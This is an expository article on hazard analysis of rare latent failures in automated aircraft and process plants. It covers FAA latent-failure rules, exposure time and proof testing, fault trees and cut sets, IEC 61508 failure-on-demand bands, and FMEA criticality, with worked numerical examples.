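# Hazard analysis of rare latent failures in AI-controlled aircraft and industrial systems

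## Latent failures and why rare ones matter in automated systems

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that works out, before an accident, how a machine could harm people and how often it might do so. This is easiest when failures are visible, as when a pump stops, a light comes on, and somebody repairs the pump. Latent failures stay hidden in the equipment for weeks or years and have no effect until something else goes wrong.

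An automatic controller may move an aircraft's elevator, the surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, while a separate circuit called a monitor compares the controller's commands with the aircraft's actual motion. When the two disagree, the monitor sounds a warning and disconnects the controller. If a component in the monitor burns out, the monitor can no longer sound the warning, but the crew can't tell while the controller is working, because a healthy monitor would also be silent. The aircraft may fly like this for months. If the controller then fails and drives the elevator the wrong way, the crew gets no warning.

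The monitor's failure was a latent failure, which *AC 25.1309-1B* defines as one that is "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". In that circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how makers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough. The controller's failure was an active failure because its effect showed at once. The labels describe the way a part fails, so the same part can have both kinds of failure. If the monitor had failed by sounding its alarm during a normal flight, the crew would have noticed within a second, and the failure would have been active.

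A failure condition is a dangerous state of the whole aircraft or plant caused by a failure, such as an elevator moving the wrong way with no warning. It can have many possible causes, and engineers set their safety targets for the condition. The FAA also wants manufacturers to treat the loss of a warning as a failure condition itself, even while the equipment it monitors still works, because the crew is less able to cope without it.

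How long the monitor could have been broken matters as much as how often monitors fail. The exposure time of a latent failure is the time between one confirmation that the part works and the next. If mechanics test the monitor every 1,000 flight hours, the exposure time is 1,000 hours, even if the monitor failed only yesterday. Engineers in process plants call this kind of scheduled check a proof test. For an emergency shutdown valve that normally stands open, the test consists of commanding the valve to close and checking whether it does.

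Regular testing of the monitor lowers the chance that the controller will fail with no working monitor behind it. Suppose the monitor and the controller each fail about once in a million hours, the monitor fails silently, and it is tested every 1,000 hours. By the end of a test interval, the chance that the monitor has already failed is roughly its failure rate times the interval, or one in a thousand. The chance, in any hour around then, that the controller fails without a working monitor is therefore about one in a billion. If nobody ever tests the monitor, that hourly chance is nearly sixty times higher by the time the aircraft has flown 60,000 hours, even though the hardware is the same.

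A test can miss some latent failures. For example, pressing a button that lights a warning lamp shows that the lamp works but does not test the comparison circuit behind it. The FAA considers periodic checks an undesirable substitute for equipment that detects failures as they happen, but accepts that eliminating every dangerous latent failure may be impractical in some designs. A second monitor that checks the first can also fail without being detected.

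The multiplication above is also valid only if the controller and the monitor fail independently. Suppose both take their airspeed from one sensor, and ice blocks it. Both then work from the same wrong number, so the comparison shows no disagreement and the alarm does not sound. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts that were supposed to be independent. The FAA lists many possible causes, including shared sensors, lost electrical power, leaking fluids, local fires, maintenance errors and mistakes in the requirements used to design both parts. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to lead to catastrophe.

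### How rare is rare enough

Regulators accept that failures will happen and ask for the worst ones to be the rarest. The FAA grades failure conditions by severity and sets a safety objective for each grade, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the condition per flight hour. Engineers calculate this average by predicting how many times the condition will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, then dividing by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

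| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | What the limit means in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | Likely to happen at least once to each aircraft |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10⁻⁵ | Unlikely on any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them |
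| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | May happen a few times across all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | Should never happen to any aircraft of the type |

The class below these covers conditions with no effect on safety and has no limit. The figures are orders of magnitude. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA accepts a calculated result within a factor of three, and for minor ones it does not ask for a calculation.

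A single aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so a rate of one in a billion per hour is easier to picture for a fleet. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years will log 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a particular catastrophic condition is expected to occur 0.09 times in those hours, so there is roughly one chance in eleven that it will ever occur in the fleet. No airline will learn from its own experience whether the true rate is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁸.

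But an aircraft has many ways to crash, and the limit applies to each one separately. According to the FAA, British regulators arrived at the limit in the 1960s and 1970s from rough estimates they made for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a maximum of one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. Checking that total for every design proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them. If a design really had a hundred, all exactly at the limit, we would expect nine catastrophes in the fleet of a thousand aircraft over thirty years.

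The figure of one hundred was an assumption, and the FAA does not treat the limits as forecasts or goals for accident rates. It defends them by pointing out that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It also does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as proof of compliance if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Rare failures get this much attention partly because engineers have dealt with so many of the common ones. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would on average wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident. When the total risk is that low, accidents that require two unlikely failures at once are no longer a negligible part of it. The FAA's *System Safety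 Assessments* (2024), the rule that tightened the treatment of latent failures, attributes some past accidents and incidents partly to design standards that did too little to address such failures.

Automation can also help hide a latent failure. For example, a plant controller may compensate for a sticking valve by opening it a little further each time. The flow stays steady and the operators see nothing wrong, but the valve keeps getting worse until the controller cannot open it any further.

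### Broken parts, built-in mistakes and functions that fall short

The burnt-out monitor is an example of random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular part will break, but large numbers of parts break at fairly steady rates, which engineers can estimate from service records. They conventionally use the rate for the middle of a part's life, after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before wear sets in. Still, the FAA says that component data are typically not precise enough to estimate the probability of a failure condition accurately, and it asks manufacturers to err on the side of caution.

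A systematic fault is an error in the requirements, design or software. For example, a programmer might store altitude in a number format that is too small, so that the value wraps round to zero above a certain height. Every copy of the software will make this error whenever the aircraft climbs above that height. Replacing the unit with a new one does not fix the fault, and a backup computer running the same program will fail in the same way.

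Performance insufficiency occurs when a function is not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken and the program contains no error. For example, a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway may work well in the conditions its designers had in mind, but place the runway fifty metres too far to the left when a low sun shines on wet tarmac. Older analysis methods look for faults, so they are not suited to this problem. The National Academies describe ISO 21448, a standard written for road vehicles, as a complement to those methods that addresses it.

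Of these three sources of wrong behaviour, only random hardware failure has a failure rate in conventional practice. *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from the software verification company Rapita Systems, explains that engineers can calculate a system's probability of failure when they know the failure rates of its components, but have no agreed way to calculate a rate for design errors. Software does not wear out. The altitude program, for example, fails whenever the aircraft climbs past the critical height, so its failure rate is the rate at which aircraft climb that high. An engineer would have to know about the error to calculate that rate in advance, and would then correct it.

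Performance insufficiency has no handbook rate either. Any figure would depend on how often difficult situations arise within the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is specified to work) and on how well the tests sampled them.

Design errors and inadequate functions can stay hidden just as a failed monitor can, often for longer because they are present from the first day of service. Strictly speaking, they are not latent failures, because the FAA treats an error as a possible cause of failures and uses "failure" only for a part that stops functioning as intended. The distinction matters for testing. A proof test will find a burnt-out component, but a unit with a design error may pass every test that mechanics give it because it works as designed.

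### Rigour in place of a probability

If nobody can calculate how often software will go wrong, regulators need to ask for something other than a failure rate. Exhaustive testing is not an option for complex systems, because engineers often cannot even list all the states such a system can enter. Aviation therefore uses development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more of it where an error could do more harm.

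DO-178C is the usual standard for airborne software. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E for software with no effect on safety. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines the level, which determines how the developers must work. At Level C, their tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, the tests must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each separate condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome. The higher levels also require people other than the original developers to do more of the checking. Under the European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, one condition for accepting a company's existing processes is that the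 company has already used them for certified software at the same level or higher.

Level A records how carefully people built and checked a program, but it doesn't give the program a failure probability. The summary table in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* is easy to misread because it prints a failure rate beside each level. Those rates are the limits for the failure conditions, and no measurements show that Level A programs fail less than once in a billion hours. So when an analysis arrives at 10⁻⁹ for a condition that involves both hardware and software, the figure is calculated from the hardware alone, and confidence in the software rests on how its developers worked.

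Industrial plants have a comparable scale, the safety integrity levels of the standard IEC 61508, which run from 1 to 4. Each level sets a numerical target for hardware failures and requirements for the development process. An emergency shutdown function at level 3, for example, must have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed.

### Latent conditions in organisations

The word "latent" has a second use in safety work. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, applied it to weaknesses that lie dormant in an organisation long before an accident, such as an inadequate training budget, a procedure that nobody can follow in the time allowed, or a regulator with too few inspectors. He first called these latent errors and latent failures, and later latent conditions. His active failures are the slips and violations of front-line workers, such as pilots and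 control-room operators. In equipment analysis, an active failure is a breakdown that is apparent at once, whatever its cause.

In the opening example, the dead monitor is a latent failure. A manager's decision to save money by testing monitors every 3,000 hours instead of every 1,000 is a latent condition. The decision triples the exposure time of every monitor in the fleet without breaking any equipment. An engineer can give the monitor a failure rate and use it in a calculation, but the manager's decision has no comparable rate, and people usually discover it only when somebody asks why the monitor had gone so long without a test.

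### The systems and the evidence

Here, "AI-controlled" describes any aircraft or industrial plant in which software reads sensors, chooses an action and moves machinery without a person approving each step. That includes autopilots, engine controls, refinery controllers, emergency shutdown systems and factory robots, many of which run on rules that engineers wrote by hand. It also includes systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that identifies a runway in a camera image. The National Academies list avionics, uncrewed aircraft and mobile robots among the safety-critical fields where engineers are now applying deep learning. The definition includes conventional automation because most recorded accidents involved it and because engineers developed the methods of hazard analysis on it. It excludes software that only drafts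 reports or answers questions.

Several kinds of evidence bear on rare latent failures, and they differ in what they can establish. Analytical models such as fault trees show which combinations of failures would cause an accident and can estimate their probability, but only for combinations that someone thought to include. Studies of analysts test how many of the hazards people find with these methods. Operating statistics come from real machines, but even millions of hours without an accident are too few to confirm that a failure happens only once in a billion hours. Simulation lets engineers examine situations too rare to wait for, and formal proof can cover every case, but both rely on models that may omit something important. Accident investigators can sometimes show from wreckage and recordings that a particular latent failure contributed, but they see only the cases that ended badly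 and often have to choose between several causes that fit the evidence.

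## Fault trees: reasoning back from the accident

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an accident, or with the dangerous state just before one, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it in 1962 for the US Air Force, which wanted to know how the Minuteman control system might launch a missile without orders. Boeing, another Minuteman contractor, took up the method and later used it on airliners. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate how often the protective systems of nuclear power stations would fail when needed, and the chemical and oil industries later adopted the method.

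### Building a tree

The analyst first writes down the top event, the thing that must not happen. The wording has to be precise enough for anyone to tell whether the event has occurred, so "loss of control" is too vague. For the aircraft with the controller and the monitor, a suitable top event is "the elevator moves the wrong way and the crew gets no warning".

The analyst then looks for the immediate causes of that event and joins them to it with a gate. Under an AND gate, all the causes must be present. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The same step is repeated for each cause until the branches end in basic events, usually failures of single parts whose rates engineers can take from service records or failure-mode tables. If the controller and the monitor share an airspeed sensor, a small version of the tree looks like this:

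- Elevator moves the wrong way with no warning (AND)
  - Controller gives a wrong command (OR)
    - C: the controller breaks down
    - S: ice blocks the airspeed sensor
  - Monitor gives no warning (OR)
    - M: the comparison circuit burns out
    - P: the monitor loses its power supply
    - S: ice blocks the airspeed sensor

To find the combinations that cause the top event, the analyst can write each AND as a multiplication and each OR as an addition:

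(C + S)(M + P + S) = CM + CP + CS + SM + SP + S

The last term is S rather than S × S because requiring the same event twice adds nothing. The three other terms that contain S are superfluous because the blocked sensor alone causes the top event. The remaining terms, S, CM and CP, are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event.

The list is useful even before anyone assigns probabilities to the failures. If a cut set has only one member, a single failure can cause the accident, and the FAA tells manufacturers to assume that single failures will happen, except those that any experienced engineer would agree cannot occur. Here the designers would have to give the monitor its own sensor. That would remove the single-member cut set, but pairs it had made superfluous would return to the list, such as a blocked controller sensor together with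 a failed monitor.

If the failures are independent, the analyst estimates the probability of the accident by multiplying the probabilities within each cut set and adding the results. The sum is slightly too high because it counts cases in which two cut sets occur together twice. For two independent events with a probability of 0.001 each, the sum is 0.002 and the exact answer is 0.001999. Engineers call this shortcut the rare-event approximation. It never underestimates the probability, but it works badly for common events. Two independent events with a probability of 0.5 each add up to 1, when the true figure is 0.75.

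### The chance that a part has already failed

A latent failure needs one more step, because the monitor may have failed long before the flight in question. Suppose it fails at a constant rate λ per hour and mechanics check it every T hours. Each check resets the chance that the monitor has failed to zero, because the mechanics either confirm that it works or replace it. After t hours the chance is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small, so it rises almost linearly to about λT just before the next check.

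On a graph this looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of a straight line that rises from zero to λT is half its peak:

average = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

A monitor that fails once in a million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours is not working 0.05% of the time on average, and there is a 0.1% chance that it has failed by the time of the next check. Some parts deteriorate with each take-off and landing instead of with each hour, and the FAA asks manufacturers to count exposure for those parts in flights.

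The formula also assumes that the check finds every failure and that λT is small. When λT is 1, the formula gives an average of 0.5, but the exact average is 0.37.

### Failure on demand in industrial plants

Process engineers use the same formula under another name. For an emergency shutdown valve, they want to know the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the valve won't close when the plant needs it to. For a single valve this is λT/2, where λ counts only the failures that are both dangerous and hidden, and T is the time between proof tests. IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels, sets a band for each level:

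| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly, failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Fewer than 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

These bands apply to functions the plant needs at most about once a year. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard sets limits per hour.

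If a valve averages two hidden dangerous failures per million hours and is proof-tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 0.0088, which is in the band for level 2. Monthly testing would lower this to 0.0007, which is in the band for level 3, but the plant would also need to meet the standard's other requirements for that level and include the failure probabilities of the sensor and logic unit that command the valve. If the plant tests the valve yearly and needs it once every ten years, we would expect one failed shutdown in about 1,100 years.

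Poor tests quickly worsen this result. Suppose the yearly test reveals only 90% of the hidden failures, and the rest remain hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The detectable failures contribute 0.0079 to the average probability of failure on demand, and the others contribute 0.0088, even though they are only a tenth of the failures. The sum is 0.017, which drops the valve to level 1.

### A worked example

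The aircraft calculation works the same way, with the controller's failure as the demand. Suppose the controller fails once in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour), the monitor fails silently at the same rate, and mechanics check the monitor every 1,000 hours. The probability that the monitor has failed averages 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the average accident rate is 10⁻⁶ × 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That is half the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition.

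Changing only the time between checks gives the following results:

| Time between checks | Highest chance that the monitor is dead | Average accident rate per hour | Against the 10⁻⁹ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (every flight) | 2 in a million | 10⁻¹² | A thousand times below |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Half |
| 2,000 hours | 1 in 500 | 10⁻⁹ | Equal |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Five times above |

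All of these figures depend on the two failures being independent. Suppose that one controller failure in a hundred also disables the monitor, perhaps because a short circuit in the controller burns out a power supply that both use. That adds a single-event cut set with a rate of 1% of 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times the limit and twenty times the independent term at 1,000-hour checks. More frequent checks do not reduce this rate, because the monitor works until the controller failure disables it.

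With 1,000-hour checks, the total would stay within the limit only if fewer than about one in 2,000 controller failures also disabled the monitor. No airline could confirm that from experience. The fleet of a thousand aircraft would see about 90 controller failures in its 90 million hours, and even at 1% we would expect only one of them to disable the monitor. A small percentage would not satisfy the FAA anyway, because it bans catastrophic single failures, so the designers have to find the shared cause and remove it.

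Process engineers quantify common-cause failures with the beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect all the duplicated parts at once. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating it. If a plant puts two of the shutdown valves in series, so that either can stop the flow, the chance that both have failed independently is about 0.0001 on average. With a beta factor of 5%, the chance that one cause has disabled both is 0.0004. Adding a third identical valve would reduce the first probability to almost zero but leave the second unchanged.

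### The FAA's rule on latent failures

A design can meet a limit on the average accident rate while exposing some aircraft to a much higher risk. Suppose a controller fails once in a hundred million hours, and its monitor is so unreliable, or so seldom checked, that at any moment one monitor in ten has failed. The average accident rate is still 10⁻⁹ per hour, but for the tenth of the fleet flying without a working monitor, the rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the average.

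*System Safety Assessments*, a rule the FAA issued in August 2024, addresses latent failures that would cause a catastrophe if one more failure occurred. The agency acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with such a failure. The rule applies to manufacturers seeking approval for new designs of large aircraft.

The manufacturer's first duty is to eliminate every significant latent failure as far as practical, and otherwise to minimize how long it can stay hidden. The FAA defines a significant latent failure as one that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more other failures or events. Where equipment that detects the failure immediately is not practical, the FAA wants designers to try automatic tests at power-up or quick checks by the pilots before they rely on mechanics' checks at long intervals.

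In the example, a self-test before each flight would cut the exposure time from 1,000 hours to 2. The manufacturer can keep the 1,000-hour check only if it explains why neither such a test nor some other protection would be practical.

Stricter conditions apply when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The monitor and the controller are such a pair. The manufacturer has to show all of the following:

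- **More fault tolerance is impractical.** This could mean a second monitor, or a circuit that detects a dead one. The FAA accepts arguments from experience and sound engineering judgment, among others, so this condition has no numerical test.
- **The remaining risk is remote.** With the monitor already dead, the chance of catastrophe from all the active failures that could follow must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The controller fails at 10⁻⁶, so it passes.
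- **The latent failures are unlikely to be present.** The probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with a given active failure must add up to no more than 1/1000. This uses the peak, λT. At 1,000 hours the monitor is exactly at the limit.

The average limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies. A check every 2,000 hours would just meet that limit, but it would fail the new rule because the monitor's chance of being dead would reach 2/1000. The last condition counts all silent failures together. If the monitor's power supply can also fail silently, at half the rate of the comparison circuit, their combined chance of failure reaches 1.5/1000 at 1,000 hours, and the mechanics would have to check both about every 670 hours.

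A manufacturer can trade the active failure rate against the latent failure probability. In the FAA's example, an active rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour goes with a latent probability of 1/1000, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires 1/10,000.

The rule also covers maintenance, because the analysis holds only if airlines carry out the checks it assumes. When the analysis depends on a scheduled check, the manufacturer must, where necessary, make it a certification maintenance requirement and list it among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which operators must follow. Manufacturers had long used such checks, but the FAA had not required them to establish mandatory inspections for these failures. The manager who wanted to extend the monitor's check interval from 1,000 to 3,000 hours could no longer do so on his own authority. Boeing and several others asked the agency to limit the mandatory checks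 to catastrophic and hazardous conditions. The FAA refused, because a hidden failure can also be one step away from a major condition. It did add the words "as necessary", because a committee of experts decides which candidate checks become mandatory.

The FAA wrote the rule partly in response to four recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board, two of which arose from the Boeing 737 rudder accidents. The rule's new requirements for jammed flight controls also use the figure of 1/1000. The manufacturer must assume that the jam has happened, and the combined probability of further failures that would then prevent a safe landing must be 1/1000 or less.

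### How the 1/1000 test became guidance

The version that the FAA proposed in December 2022 applied the 1/1000 test much more broadly, to every significant latent failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate, except where meeting the test was also impractical.

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the 1/1000 limit would apply however many other failures an accident required. A latent failure that mattered only if four other parts also broke would face the same limit as one that needed a single further failure to cause disaster. The company suggested moving the limit into guidance. Aviation authorities in Brazil and Canada asked for the text to match the European rule, which had no such limit for latent failures in general, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked why the two differed. The FAA agreed to the change, noting that the advisory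 group whose 2010 report led to the rule had recommended 1/1000 only for pairs of failures that would be catastrophic together.

The 1/1000 figure is now law for those pairs and an accepted way to show compliance for other latent failures. Manufacturers can also comply by showing that the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA recognises that meeting 1/1000 can do harm, for instance if mechanics would have to take a system apart on the flight line, where they are more likely to reassemble it wrongly than in a suitable workshop. The move may have only a modest practical effect, because the proposal already had an exception for impractical cases, but manufacturers no longer have to argue for that exception when a fault is deeply buried.

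Garmin also persuaded the FAA to waive the duty to eliminate or minimise a latent failure if the system would still meet its safety objectives with that failure assumed to be present. This exemption wouldn't apply to the monitor in the example, because once the monitor has failed, a single controller failure is catastrophic. EASA's rule has no such exemption, but the FAA does not consider the difference significant, since assuming that a part has already failed is a cautious way to calculate.

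The other differences are mostly in wording. The Americans write "fault tolerance" where the Europeans write "redundancy", because the FAA thought "redundancy" could be read as an order to install duplicate parts. The FAA did identify a significant difference in a companion rule on how system failures affect the aircraft's structure. The American version of that rule covers any single failure, regardless of probability, while the European version covers failure conditions that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. This comparison is the FAA's own, and the agency expects no difference in the resulting level of safety.

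### What exactly should engineers average?

For the pair in the example, it is clear what to count because the accident happens as soon as the controller fails. It is less clear when the failure condition is itself latent, as the loss of the monitor is. The FAA wants manufacturers to classify the loss of such a warning as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, unless they can show otherwise.

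One way to calculate the rate is to count how often monitors fail, which gives 10⁻⁶ per hour, well within the limit. The other is to divide the average chance that the monitor is not working on a given flight by the length of the flight. If mechanics check the monitor every 1,000 hours and flights last 2 hours, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ divided by 2, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. That is 25 times the limit, and mechanics would have to check the monitor every 40 hours to meet it.

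MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk* argues for the second method. It is an article on a personal website, and its author says he helped write the latest update of ARP 4761, an industry guide to safety assessment. Suppose a hidden failure that leaves an aircraft one step from catastrophe occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. If each failure lasts 10 flights before a check reveals it, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state. If checks are less frequent and each failure lasts 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000, so the risk is a thousand times higher even though the failure rate is the same.

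That argument seems hard to answer as a point about risk, but it is less clear what the FAA meant. Its *System Design and Analysis*, the draft circular that accompanied the 2022 proposal, defines the average as predicted occurrences divided by fleet hours, which sounds like the first method. MathPages replies that a condition "occurs" on every flight on which it is present, and that the formulas in the draft's appendix followed the second method.

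The FAA then rewrote the appendix for the final circular. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* criticizes the FAA for doing so without public comment and says the result makes no mathematical sense. The criticism of the formula looks justified. According to the text, the engineer should calculate the probability for each flight, add these up and divide by the number of flights. But for a part in an unknown condition, the formula divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights. If we take that flight to be the last one before the check, the formula gives 10⁻⁶ per hour for the monitor, which is just its failure rate.

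MathPages also says that nobody can use the published circular to show compliance, which seems too strong. An engineer who follows the circular's words instead of its formula gets the right answer for the controller and the monitor, and the 1/1000 test is in the rule itself, so it does not depend on the appendix. The circular is also only one acceptable method, so manufacturers can propose the earlier formula, which EASA still uses. The dispute matters most for major conditions that are entirely latent.

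A related disagreement concerns dangers that exist only in one phase of flight. Suppose a condition can occur only during landing, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by ten hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit for catastrophic conditions. The FAA says to divide by one hour, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ and exceeds the limit, because it does not want hours of safe cruising to dilute the risk of the landing. MathPages objects that the division is meant only to make aircraft with long and short flights comparable, and that the risk of a flight is the same whether the danger is spread out or concentrated in its last few minutes.

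### What a fault tree can miss

A tree contains only the events the analysts thought of, and two teams analysing the same system may draw different trees. Engineers therefore also work in the other direction, from a list of parts and the ways each can fail. The FAA warns that such lists typically cover only the dominant kinds of failure. It gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can prevent the monitor from detecting a problem. The tree can then show where such an obscure failure would do the most damage.

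Human error is difficult to include in a fault tree. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by crews or mechanics. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly. The example tree relies on this assumption because it treats every controller failure as harmless if the monitor is working. Specialists review such assumptions and may test them in a simulator, but the final number does not include any remaining doubt.

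Engineers have to check the assumption of independence separately, through common-cause analysis. They go through the aircraft compartment by compartment to see what a leak or a fire could reach. They trace everything that a single outside event, such as a bird strike, could damage. They also look for shared designs, power supplies and maintenance. For example, a mechanic who misunderstands the instructions may set two monitors wrongly, and giving the jobs to different people makes that less likely. When engineers find a shared cause they cannot remove, they add it to the tree as a separate event, like the blocked sensor.

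The formulas also assume constant failure rates. Two identical valves installed on the same day will wear out at about the same time, so the second is most likely to fail just when the first has failed. The FAA tells manufacturers to assess this kind of wear when they schedule checks, and to set replacement times where wear could become dangerous within the aircraft's life.

An ordinary AND gate does not account for the order of failures. Suppose an analyst multiplies the chance that the controller fails during a 1,000-hour interval by the chance that the monitor does. The result is one in a million per interval, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is twice the correct figure. In half of the cases where both fail, the controller fails first, while the monitor is still working, and the crew gets its warning.

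This mistake overstated the risk, but timing errors can also understate it. For the two shutdown valves, multiplying the two average failure probabilities gives (λT)²/4. The correct average is (λT)²/3 if operators test both valves on the same day, because both are then most likely to have failed in the same weeks before the next test. Testing them six months apart lowers the correct average by more than a third, with each valve still tested only once a year.

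Dynamic fault trees add gates that represent these effects. A priority AND gate, for instance, produces its output only if the failures happen in a stated order. To solve such a tree, engineers often turn it into a Markov model, which lists the system's states and the rates at which it moves between them. The example needs only four states: both parts working, the monitor dead, the controller failed with a warning, and the accident. But a system of twenty parts that can each be working or broken has more than a million states. Analysts therefore usually keep ordinary trees for most of the system and use dynamic ones for the small sections where the order of failures matters.

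## Failure-mode tables and control-structure analysis

The list of parts that engineers use to check a fault tree usually comes from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They take each part in turn, list the ways it could fail, and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. An FMEA can reveal dangerous effects that nobody was looking for because it starts from the parts, while a fault tree starts from an accident that somebody has already imagined.

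The US armed forces set out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949 in a procedure called MIL-P-1629, according to Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. NASA was using it by the time of the Apollo missions. ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a guide for hospitals, credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry during the controversy over the Pinto's safety. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) points out that Ford and Toyota were both using it before 1977, the year some writers say Ford invented it.

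The best-known military standard for failure-mode tables is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A. The department withdrew it in 1998, but its rules for hidden failures are still a good introduction to the subject.

### Three rows for a fuel tank

Suppose a pump fills a 10-metre-deep storage tank with diesel from a pipeline. A gauge measures the pressure at the bottom and converts it into a fuel level, and a controller stops the pump when the gauge reads 9 metres. If the fuel reaches 9.5 metres anyway, an independent float switch closes a shut-off valve in the inlet pipe without involving the controller. The valve normally stands open.

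For each part, the analyst goes through a list of typical failures. The part might operate too early, fail to operate when it should, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or give a degraded one. The analyst then traces the effect on the part itself, on the assembly around it and on the whole system, and records how the operators would find out. Each failure also gets a severity category, from I (may cause death or the loss of the system) to IV (causes only an unscheduled repair). A shortened table for the tank could look like this:

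| Failure | Effect if everything else works | How the operators find out | Severity alone | Effect of a second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge freezes at one reading | Pump runs on until the switch closes the valve | Reading stays flat while the pump runs, then the valve closes | III | Not required, because the operators can detect the first |
| Switch does not respond to high fuel | None | No indication | IV | If the gauge freezes, the tank overflows (I) |
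| Valve does not close | None | No indication | IV | If the gauge freezes, the tank overflows (I) |

"No indication" in the third column marks a latent failure. A failed switch looks the same as a working one as long as the fuel stays below 9.5 metres. A yearly proof test would find the failure, but the standard still classes it as undetectable because the operator cannot notice it during normal work. Each part needs more rows than the table shows, such as one for the valve closing without a command, which the operators would notice at once because the flow would stop.

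The analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system, which makes the dead switch a Category IV problem because its only consequence is a repair. For undetectable failures, the standard therefore requires the analyst to add a second failure and check whether the pair could be catastrophic or critical. The analyst must also examine safety devices under the conditions that make them necessary. Both rules move the switch from the bottom of the severity scale to the top. A stuck gauge and an inoperative high-level switch also preceded the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

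The standard then ranks the failures by a criticality number:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the fraction of its failures that take this form, t is the operating time, and β is the probability that the failure leads to the loss. Suppose the float switch fails 2.5 times per million hours, 80% of its failures leave it unresponsive, the gauge freezes once in ten years, and operators test the switch annually. An unresponsive switch goes undetected for six months on average, so β, the chance that the gauge freezes in that time, is about 0.05. For a year of 8,760 hours, C is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760, or about 0.0009. We would expect one overflow in roughly 1,100 years, which matches the result from the formula for failure on demand.

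Exposure time enters the calculation only through β. If the plant tests the switch only every five years, β rises to about 0.2, moving from the standard's "possible loss" range to its "probable loss" range. But the standard describes β as the analyst's judgment and does not require it to be calculated from the test interval. An analyst who wrote 0.05 when tests were annual could easily keep that figure after the schedule changed.

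### Risk priority numbers

The car industry adopted a simpler ranking. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a 10 for detection means the team's checks are very unlikely to find the problem. It multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

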